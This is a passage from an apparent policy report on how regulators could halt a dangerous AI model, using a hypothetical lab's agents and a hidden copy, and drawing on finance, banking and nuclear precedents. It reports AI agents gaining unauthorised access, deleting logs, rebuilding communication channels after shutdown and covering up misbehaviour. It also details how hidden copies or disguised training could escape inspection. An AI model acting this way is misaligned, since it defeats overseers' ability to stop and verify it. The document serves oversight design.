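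Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it. In July 2012 a technician installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the flag, a setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg.

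When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept trading because it had no counter to stop it. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

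From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which was not connected to the software that sent the orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

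The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That left Power Peg on those servers too, and new orders activated it. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a software failure, but it tries to repair the system without stopping it, and it works only if that change caused the problem. Larkfield would make the same mistake if it responded to Tern's behaviour by loading last month's checkpoint while thousands of agents kept working. It should cut off the agents before looking for the cause.

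The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, an engineer has to decide alone whether to cut off a system that carries about 1 per cent of US share trading. Stopping the fault five minutes sooner would have saved Knight about $50 million. If a needless disconnection would have cost $5 million in lost business, an engineer who saw even a 1 in 10 chance of a fault that serious had good reason to disconnect. Few people will make that calculation under pressure if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm. Larkfield should therefore name someone on every shift who may halt Tern without asking anyone, and write down the signs that require a halt.

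While improving something else, Knight accidentally disabled the counter that made Power Peg stop. Larkfield could break its own shutdown procedure the same way. Its engineers change their software every day, so a procedure that worked in January may not work in June. They need to test it after any change to the gateway, the credentials or the agent software, as well as in the occasional full-day drill.

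### Orders against a share or a bank

Some dangers call for an official's judgement instead of a numerical threshold. The SEC can suspend trading in any stock for up to ten business days to protect investors and the public interest. According to its *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC may act because information about the company is outdated or doubtful, or because it suspects manipulation. The SEC accepts that a suspension often makes the price fall steeply, which hurts existing shareholders.

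The SEC gives no warning before it suspends trading in a company's stock, both to protect its investigation and to avoid harming a company that it may decide not to suspend. The FRONTIER Act would normally require notice before a provisional order, which could similarly cause harm by giving a disloyal employee time to copy the weights. Congress could add that risk to the reasons for skipping the notice.

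When a ten-day trading suspension ends, exchange-listed shares start trading again immediately. For shares traded outside the exchanges, dealers cannot resume quoting prices until a broker has reviewed current information about the company and, in most cases, the brokers' own regulatory body has processed a form. Requiring a review before restarting is safer for a model, because waiting ten days doesn't make an agent less likely to break into a power company.

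Temporary cease-and-desist orders against banks are closer to the provisional order that Larkfield received. Ordinarily, a bank regulator serves a notice of charges, holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later and, if it proves its case, issues an order that takes effect after another 30 days. Section 1818(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets the regulator order the bank to stop an unsafe practice at once if the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, weaken it or harm its depositors before those proceedings finish. The judge in the phenformin case used much the same test for an "imminent" hazard, but the banking test has the advantage of being written into the statute. A temporary order takes effect on service and usually lasts until the proceedings end, though the bank has ten days to ask a court to block it.

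The same section covers a bank whose records are so incomplete that the regulator can't determine its financial condition. The regulator can order the bank to stop whatever activity caused the gaps, or to restore the records, without showing that the bank is in danger of failing. An AI law could copy this almost word for word. Under that law, if Tern's agents had been deleting their logs, the Secretary could stop every agent whose actions Larkfield could not reconstruct, so Larkfield would gain nothing from keeping poor records.

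### Closing Silicon Valley Bank

When a bank has run out of cash, an order to stop is little help because its customers still need their money. The regulator instead puts the bank into receivership, taking legal control of the business to sell it or wind it up. Failed US banks with insured deposits go through this process rather than bankruptcy (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The receiver is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000.

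Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, with about $209 billion in assets. The *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) from California's banking regulator (the DFPI) and a timeline by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cover most of its last days.

| Time in March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | The bank announces a loss of about $1.8 billion on investments it has sold, and its parent company tries to raise capital |
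| Thursday 9, over eight hours | Customers ask to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits |
| Thursday 9, close of business | The bank's cash balance is about $958 million below zero, and it fails to cover payments due through the Federal Reserve |
| Friday 10, morning | California's regulator takes possession and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 | The FDIC receives offers for the bank but has no time to complete a sale |
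| Sunday 12, about 6:37 p.m. Eastern time | Federal officials announce that depositors will have all their money the next day |
| Monday 13 | The bank's 17 branches open for normal hours |
| Sunday 26 | First Citizens Bank agrees to buy the deposits and loans |

On the Thursday, customers were asking to withdraw almost $90 million a minute. The regulator closed the bank the next morning, during the business day and with no buyer announced, which Fortune (2023) took as a sign of how dire things had become. The closure order is two pages long. It could be that short because a negative cash balance and a missed payment are easy to establish and together show that a bank can't meet its debts. No fact that easy to establish would show that Tern was about to black out a region.

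Under the FDIC's first plan for Silicon Valley Bank, depositors would have access to their accounts by Monday morning, but uninsured depositors would get only an advance on what they were owed, with more to follow as the FDIC sold the bank's assets, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). This was a serious problem because 94 per cent of the deposits were uninsured, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026). Officials wanted a solution before Asian markets opened on Sunday evening. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the Treasury Secretary agreed to protect every depositor on the advice of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, after consulting the President. The FDIC then moved all the deposits to a bridge bank, which it runs temporarily until it finds a buyer.

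Most customers therefore could not use the bank for one working day and a weekend. That is impressive, but the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general that beSpacific quotes.

### Plans written before a failure

Nicodemus (2023) reports that the FDIC's vice chairman, Travis Hill, blamed part of the delay in the sale on the bank's inability to fill a data room, the collection of documents that potential buyers examine. The FDIC also lacked quick access to good financial data and lists of key employees. Delay is harmful because customers and staff leave while the regulator looks for a buyer. An FDIC speech republished by Compliance Alliance compares a bridge bank to a melting ice cube and says that planning for large regional banks should aim mainly at a sale over the first weekend.

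Large banks must file resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how regulators could close or sell the bank without stopping the services that other people need. Each plan lists those services, the staff and suppliers they depend on, and the contracts that a failure could interrupt. Most of this has an obvious equivalent at Larkfield.

| A bank's plan identifies | Larkfield's plan would identify |
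|---|---|
| Services that must continue, such as payments | Customer services that run on Osprey, security monitoring, payroll |
| Suppliers of those services, and whether their contracts survive a failure | The cloud provider, and whether it could cut off all of Larkfield's servers after an order against Tern |
| Key employees | The engineers who can stop and restart each service |
| Records that a buyer would need | A current list of models, copies, servers and credentials |
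| How to separate one business from another | How to lock Tern's files without locking Osprey's |

Congress could require AI companies to file such plans. The AI Kill Switch Act would already make some of them maintain the ability to shut a system down, and requiring them to explain in writing how they would do so would be a modest addition. The requirement would be harder to enforce on AI companies than on banks. Regulators can take away the charter and deposit insurance that a bank depends on, but Larkfield needs neither to run Tern. Congress would have to include a separate penalty for inadequate plans, perhaps a limit on how many agents a company may run until it submits a better one.

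The information would be very useful in the first two hours of a halt, and collecting it would force Larkfield to discover problems such as shared accounts before they mattered. But the plan would go out of date quickly and would be valuable to an attacker. It could also become a formality. Knight's written description of its controls omitted important systems. Its compliance staff had concluded that the controls satisfied Rule 15c3-5, mostly by listing them and confirming that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router failed. Its chief executive had signed the yearly certificate less than five months before the router failed. These risks are good reasons to require a practice halt along with the plan and to have the regulator check a few randomly chosen entries, rather than to have no plan.

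### Whether a regulator could run a halted laboratory

Under an ordinary stop order, even with a plan, the government relies on Larkfield to shut down a model that Larkfield may badly want to keep using. A receiver would control the servers, accounts and weights directly, and could instruct the staff who know where the copies are. It could also keep Osprey running for customers and pay salaries, as the FDIC kept the branches open.

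But a halt would lack several things that made the bank's closure work. The FDIC kept the bank's main activity going under new control, while a halt is meant to stop the laboratory's. Regulators also knew the business. California's banking commissioner told the Senate that her department examines each bank on site every 12 or 18 months and checks its figures every quarter (Hewlett, 2023). An AI regulator might have only a few engineers who had worked on a system like Tern. It would also have no insurance fund to pay the bills, and Larkfield's engineers could leave for a competitor within days.

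There would also be no obvious buyer. Deposits and loans are much the same at any bank, so another bank can take them over. The companies best able to use Tern are Larkfield's rivals, and selling it to one of them would move the danger rather than end it. The government could keep the weights, but then officials would control one of the most capable models in the country, which is a much greater temptation than the power to switch it off. Larkfield might also be solvent. Its owners would argue, often rightly, that taking over a healthy company because one of its products is dangerous goes far beyond what safety requires.

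Financial regulators also have milder options than stopping trading or closing a bank. Hewlett says bank supervisors leave daily management to the bank, but her department can order a bank to find competent managers by a deadline, subject to the regulators' approval. After Knight's 2012 failure, the SEC had the firm hire an independent consultant at its own expense, give the consultant access to its files and staff, and either adopt the consultant's recommendations or propose alternatives. Knight also paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

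A stop order could borrow from both by appointing a custodian for the halted model alone. The custodian would control Tern's weights and the servers that had run it, while Larkfield's managers kept running everything else. This would need a few specialists instead of a government team able to operate an AI company. A custodian might be unnecessary if the company had obeyed promptly. If Larkfield had hidden demo-7 on purpose, the Secretary would have good reason to ask a court for wider control, because the managers could no longer be trusted to search for other copies.

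## Proving that the model has stopped

The government would see much the same thing from outside whether Larkfield hid demo-7, forgot it or switched it off. The data centres would keep drawing power in all three cases, because Larkfield would move its older model, Osprey, onto the servers that had run Tern. Nearly all the records that could show which of these happened are on Larkfield's computers, and the people who understand those records work for Larkfield.

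The company may also mistakenly believe that the model has stopped, so an inspection has to catch oversights as well as lies. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI was still shutting down a checkpoint days after its staff had reported that all such work had stopped.

### The company confirms and the agency checks

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must first confirm to the Secretary of Homeland Security that it has carried out the order. The Secretary, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, must then verify this by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". An audit compares the company's records and procedures with what the order required. Telemetry can show activity as it happens. Inspectors on site can look at the machines, and a forensic review searches disks and memory for traces of what ran on them.

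The sequence is sensible because the company's statement gives inspectors something specific to test. If Larkfield lists 995 servers as stopped, inspectors can prove the list wrong by finding Tern running on one of them. Under the bill, the Secretary could also put the executive who signed the statement under oath. That would discourage lying, but an executive who had never heard of demo-7 could swear to the list in good faith.

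The clause has weaknesses. The word "or" lets the Secretary rely on telemetry alone, which usually comes from the company's own software. The company must confirm "as soon as practicable". Verification becomes mandatory only after that, and the bill sets no deadline for it. The Secretary could investigate sooner and subpoena testimony and documents, but the bill does not explicitly grant a right to enter a data centre or read a server's memory. If Larkfield refused, the government might have to go to court while the agents kept working.

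The bill also forgives a trivial violation or a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late notice or a missing entry in a list. But Larkfield could call demo-7 a technical defect, even though demo-7 can keep 40 agents working. Congress could keep the grace period for paperwork and exclude any copy of the model that is still running.

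### What each kind of evidence can show

No single record proves that Tern has stopped. Each of the sources below misses something that another might reveal.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Who called Tern, when and by which route | Some routes keep no logs; people or agents can delete entries |
| Revoked credentials | That a particular key no longer works | A copy with its own password still answers |
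| Accounts of computing capacity | Whether declared work explains all the processor time | Inflated figures for permitted jobs can cover hidden ones |
| Power measurements | Whether machines are busy, and sometimes whether they are training a model | Tern and Osprey may look alike |
| Network measurements | Which machines exchange data, and how much | Encryption hides the contents; permitted traffic can carry forbidden work |
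| Checks on loaded weights | Which model a machine holds at that moment | Compression changes the weights; someone can remove the copy beforehand |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and informal arrangements that records leave out | Staff may not know, or may fear for their jobs |

Logs are the obvious place to start, but someone has to understand them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. A careful search of old logs can therefore reveal a lot, but a single search that finds nothing does not prove that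 the model has stopped.

The agents may also tamper with the logs, as some of Tern's have done. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their observability tools, which record what those systems do, as security-critical infrastructure. Larkfield could send a copy of each log entry to an outside party as soon as its software writes it. If an agent then deleted Larkfield's copy, the outside party would still have one. But Larkfield would have to set this up before the halt, and it wouldn't help with a machine that keeps no logs.

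Inspectors can test whether credentials still work instead of reading a list of cancelled ones. Suppose they ask 20 engineers to each send Tern a request in the usual way. The main gateway is closed, but the shared settings file redirects the requests to demo-7, where a copy of the model still answers. An audit of the gateway's logs would miss that copy. The test finds it only because the engineers' software is set up to reach demo-7. If three people had deliberately hidden a copy, requests from anyone else would not reach it.

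Larkfield accounts for its computing capacity by listing how many hours its machines were available and what used them. A thousand servers provide 24,000 server-hours a day. If declared jobs account for 99 per cent of that, the other 240 server-hours may be idle time, repairs or ten servers running Tern all day. At demo-7's speed, ten servers could keep 400 agents running. The share of internal inference that Charnock and colleagues want developers to report would be little help here, because a monthly average is much too coarse to reveal one server.

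Checking the weights loaded in a server's memory comes closest to showing whether Tern is still running. If their hash matches the recorded hash of Tern's weights, the server holds Tern. A mismatch doesn't rule Tern out, because demo-7 runs a compressed version with a different hash. Inspectors should therefore require Larkfield to explain every large model they find in memory, whatever its name. They could also give an unexplained model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with Tern's. This test would itself run Tern, so it would need a sealed environment and the Secretary's permission.

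The four log-checking servers make verification harder because they may lawfully run Tern for 72 hours, so finding it there would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to check that those servers produce only about as much text as log-checking needs and send it only to the security team.

Interviews are useful mainly for learning where to look. The researcher and the engineer who know about demo-7 might both honestly answer no if asked whether Tern was still running. They would be more likely to remember demo-7 if asked to name every machine on which they had ever used a copy.

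A whistleblower is more likely to reveal deliberate concealment, especially if many people are involved. If ten people know that managers are secretly running Tern, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that somebody does is about 40 per cent. With two people, it is about 10 per cent. The July FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for the public, presumably including employees, to report critical safety incidents. Its definition of such an incident covers a model that escapes control but does not clearly cover managers who defy a stop order. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no reporting channel for staff and no protection against retaliation. A stop order should at least name an official whom Larkfield's employees may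 contact directly.

### Measuring what the processors are doing

Larkfield already has some of the necessary equipment. Data centres meter their electricity, record network traffic and use security cameras. Some AI processors also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the software it has loaded. But researchers are still working out how to turn these measurements into proof that a company is not running something else. Much of their work concerns treaties between rival countries, where inspectors cannot trust the operator at all.

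Power measurements are best at revealing training. Large training runs use many processors in step, so the processors' combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had declared as inference but not otherwise disguised, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

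Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only varying the work in each step by an extreme amount succeeded. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale trials, training this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. These findings are encouraging for the part of Larkfield's order that forbids training, but much less useful for the ban on inference, because people and agents send requests at irregular times, and Osprey would produce a pattern similar to Tern's.

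*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to one type of Nvidia processor. A sensor on each processor can reveal activity that a meter for the whole building would average away. But someone would have to install thousands of sensors and keep the company from interfering with them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a stricter form of computing accounts. The operator would keep a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier would repeat some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match and too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden job, the operator has probably complied. The paper also proposes limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. This would prevent the group from joining a large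 training run but still allow text inference. The limit could therefore help enforce a halt to training, but not a halt to inference.

The newer *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The engineers' requests to demo-7 would match no declared job if it were in a monitored building, but they would go unrecorded if it were under a desk somewhere else.

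To find undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, supplier records and satellite images, including infrared ones, but acknowledges that a well-hidden data centre could escape them all. Although these methods might reveal a secret building full of processors, they would miss one extra server in a known building.

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence of which model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to one set of weights and then prove that a given reply came from them. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The proof does not reveal the weights, so Larkfield could show that a reply came from Osprey without handing over the model.

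The main obstacle to proving replies is the extra computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per processor over ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A company with thousands of agents could not afford to prove every reply, but at the lower figure, proving one in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to its computing bill. Checking one proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes around 17 seconds. The software also needs more scrutiny, because Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

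Even a perfect version would prove only that the replies Larkfield declared came from Osprey. Another machine could still have sent replies from Tern, so inspectors still need a way to look at machines the company has not told them about.

### Three hundred random checks

The simplest way to test whether the model has stopped is to check machines at random. Suppose a company has 100,000 machines and 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, secretly run the forbidden model. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a machine that isn't running it. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one machine that is. If *p* is the hidden share and *n* the number of checks, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

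This result depends heavily on the hidden share and assumes that the model is still on the machine when the inspector looks. The table shows the chance of finding at least one forbidden copy in 300 checks if the company first clears none, half or nine-tenths of the hidden machines.

| Machines running the forbidden model | None cleared | Half cleared | Nine-tenths cleared | Checks needed for 95 per cent if none cleared |
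|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 95% | 78% | 26% | About 300 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26% | 14% | 3% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% | About 30,000 |

The value of a clean result depends on how many machines the company would need in order to cheat. Suppose the Secretary initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the company is cheating. If cheating would take 1 per cent of the machines, 300 clean checks reduce that chance to about 0.5 per cent. If it would take only 0.1 per cent, they reduce it to about 7.6 per cent. The inspectors should therefore work out how many machines would be enough to do harm before they choose the size of the sample. Three hundred checks may be plenty if the worry is a secret research programme, but they are far too few if it is agents that hold a power company's passwords.

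Larkfield is small enough to check every server. Ten inspectors spending ten minutes on each of its 1,000 servers would finish in about 17 hours, whereas a random sample of 300 would have only a 30 per cent chance of including demo-7. Sampling makes more sense for companies with hundreds of thousands of machines, or for repeated checks after a full one.

In either case, the inspectors should choose servers from all the company's machines, using purchase records, network scans and a walk through the building to find any that the company has not listed. If they choose from Larkfield's inventory of Tern, they cannot pick demo-7, because it is missing from that inventory.

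A dishonest company could also evade the inspection by moving the model to machines that the inspectors had already visited. Ten inspectors need about five hours for 300 checks, while someone could move demo-7's weights to another machine in 40 seconds. To prevent this, the inspectors could keep the sample secret until they arrive, block large transfers between machines while they work, and copy the memory of all the chosen servers at the same moment. Each precaution interrupts permitted work, so Larkfield would have reason to want a short inspection.

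One inspection is not enough if the model can start running again afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had used for messages and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. If 0.1 per cent of a large company's machines run the forbidden model, and it does not learn to avoid the inspectors, one unannounced round of 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of finding it. Ten weekly rounds raise the chance to 95 per cent, but the model might do harm in the first week.

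### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what outsiders can learn with a company's cooperation. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not inspecting a halted model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

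According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR received data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for training, along with test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Even with this access, METR was unsure of its estimate that progress had doubled in speed, and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

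METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public version of the August risk report said AI had sped up work by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above two was plausible. The public statement was defensible but conveyed more certainty than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without access to the private report, outsiders would have had much less reason to question the public wording.

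The public still cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. By contrast, in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, with exceptions noted in the text, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

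The most worrying detail for a stop order is that Anthropic dropped one of METR's checks midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an inspector trying to prove that Tern had stopped would need this kind of information and could not let Larkfield withdraw it.

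The evaluator, METR, also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was open about this, but a public inspector should have access that does not depend on a company's goodwill, and rules about its staff taking jobs with the companies it inspects.

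### Who should do the checking

A government institute has the strongest claim to decide whether a company has obeyed a government order. It has no client to please, and the law can give it access that the company cannot withdraw. Governments also employ some people with relevant skills. Charnock and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found several ways around them. But breaking a safeguard is a different job from finding one server in a data centre, and a team that arrived after the order would have to learn Larkfield's systems under time pressure. Officials might also be pressed to find a violation at a company the President disliked, or to overlook one at a company he favoured.

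Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed verification organisations would already know the systems, because they would assess the very largest developers continuously and could question staff as well as read records. Each organisation would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first. The organisation would also have to describe any material limit on what it was allowed to see. Under such a rule, METR would have had to report the dropped check to a regulator as a limitation.

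These organisations have weaknesses too. The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, which gives the verifier a reason to be agreeable. The bill addresses this by including rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing the licence. Its regular assessments cover whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately, not specifically whether one model is off, so the stop order should explicitly assign the verifier to check that.

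The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would be closer still, with permanent employee-level access. They could notice that Tern was answering requests on a Sunday night, when no inspection was due. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That matters less once the government has ordered a halt, because the evaluator only needs to see a violation and report it. The more serious problems are that the access is voluntary and that an ordinary employee may not be able to see every cluster or weight file. Larkfield's evaluators would need the same access as the engineers who run its servers.

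Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to obtain the evidence on which a stop depends. The same right would also help them check the halt afterwards. At Larkfield, the evaluator already inside could reasonably watch the shutdown and test the credentials on the first day, while government inspectors choose the random sample and decide whether the company has complied. Nuclear regulators already combine daily familiarity with public authority by keeping resident inspectors at power plants.

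### Trade secrets and the inspectors' own security

Larkfield has good reasons to worry about this much access, since an inspector who has seen its code and research plans might later work for a rival. Attackers also target inspectors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A government office holding copies of every company's weights would be a far more attractive target.

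Most of these worries concern evidence that inspectors do not need. METR was studying how Anthropic improves its models, which is close to the company's most valuable secret. To check a halt, an inspector mainly needs to know which machines are running, what they have loaded and who can reach them. A hash can identify Tern without revealing how Larkfield trained it. Inspectors can also compare weights on Larkfield's premises, with a tool that both sides have examined, and take away only the results.

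The bills already include some protection for confidential company information. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require its yearly auditors to work on its premises and let it restrict their note-taking and copying. Those restrictions are tolerable when an auditor is reviewing a policy, but they could ruin a halt inspection, because an inspector needs yesterday's list of running machines to tell whether one has disappeared. The order should let inspectors keep server lists, hashes and access records in encrypted storage, while the weights and source code stay at Larkfield.

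The public needs less detail than the inspectors, but more than a statement that the company is "compliant". The Secretary could publish how many machines the inspectors checked, how they chose them, what they found and whether the company limited the inspectors' access. If Larkfield objects that even the number of machines helps its competitors, the Secretary could publish the share checked instead. The share would also be more useful to readers who don't know whether 300 machines is 300 out of a thousand or out of a hundred thousand.

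## How nuclear regulators shut a reactor and let it restart

When a nuclear power station stops, the grid's operators notice within seconds because it normally supplies hundreds of megawatts, so nobody has to sample machines to confirm the shutdown. Making the reactor safe takes much longer, and getting permission to restart it has sometimes taken two years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a shutdown using licences, inspectors and technical limits that were in place before anything went wrong.

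### Stopping the reaction and removing the heat

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them ends the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on producing heat, called decay heat, which nobody can switch off. A common approximation for the share of full power that remains is:

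*P*/*P*₀ = 0.0622 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

Here *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The table applies the formula to a shutdown after a year of steady operation at Surry 1, a Virginia reactor that produced 2,441 megawatts of heat at full power. More detailed methods give somewhat higher figures for the first day.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
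|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 147 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 25 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 11 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 6 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 3 MW |

The 11 megawatts of heat left after a day could boil away about 17 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces that water, the fuel can melt. On 28 March 1979, the chain reaction at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped within seconds of the first fault, but operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling and about half the core melted.

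Operators therefore aim for "cold shutdown", in which the chain reaction is off and the cooling water is below about 93°C, too cool to boil at ordinary pressure. They cool the reactor gradually because rapid cooling strains the steel. They then need pumps, electricity and staff to keep it in that safe state. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* explains that a plant must be able to "maintain a safe shutdown condition" even after the strongest earthquake it is designed to withstand.

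Tern needs less upkeep during a halt than a shut reactor because files give off no heat, but somebody still has to keep the weights locked, guard the keys and look out for copies such as demo-7. Larkfield's order should name the person responsible for each of these jobs and require regular reports for as long as the halt lasts.

### Letters, orders and limits agreed in advance

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. Section 2.202 of the agency's rules (eCFR) lets it make an order to a licence holder effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The agency must give its reasons. The wilful-violation ground would be useful in an AI law, because the Secretary could act at once against a company that had deliberately hidden a copy of its model, without first proving how dangerous the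 copy was.

The NRC often uses milder measures than an order, such as a bulletin asking many plants for information or a confirmatory action letter recording what a company has agreed to do. The commissioners later agreed to distinguish orders from "mere demands for information", which carry no right to a hearing, according to Chilk's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*. Officials can therefore ask an urgent question without starting a legal case.

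Some shutdowns need no decision by the NRC. Each licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working and require the plant to shut down if too much of it fails. In 1979, staff at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts found faults in some snubbers, devices that stop pipes from jerking during an earthquake. The specifications required a shutdown, so the plant stopped without an order.

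Plants must also keep operating records and report certain faults. The NRC stations resident inspectors at them to watch the work and check the records. In November 1979 the resident inspector at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found that the plant had breached a specification requiring two separate emergency cooling systems while the reactor is producing power. The NRC responded with a notice of violation, proposed fines and an order changing the licence. An inspector arriving a week later might have found both systems working and no obvious sign of the breach.

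### Five reactors and a mistake in addition

A much larger case had also begun at Beaver Valley that March. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a computer program to calculate whether the plant's pipes could withstand an earthquake. Earthquakes shake a plant both horizontally and vertically, and each movement can push a pipe in either direction. If the program predicted a force of +10 from the horizontal shaking and −8 from the vertical, it added them and got 2. But the two forces may not peak together or act in opposite directions, so engineers should have combined them with a method such as the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 12.8. A pipe support designed for a force of 2 could break under that load.

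Stone & Webster, a contractor, told the plant on 2 October 1978 that it had found an error in some pipe calculations, and the plant reported it to the NRC on 26 October. Within about a week, an NRC inspector rightly asked whether the error affected other pipes or other plants, but the people who could answer worked for Stone & Webster. The owner first replied that its report had been mistaken, and in December it reported that it had corrected the problem. It did not explain the faulty addition until a meeting on 8 March 1979, five months after Stone & Webster reported the error. In a letter to Congress, the NRC said it was "troubled" by the delay and had opened a special inspection (NRC, 1979).

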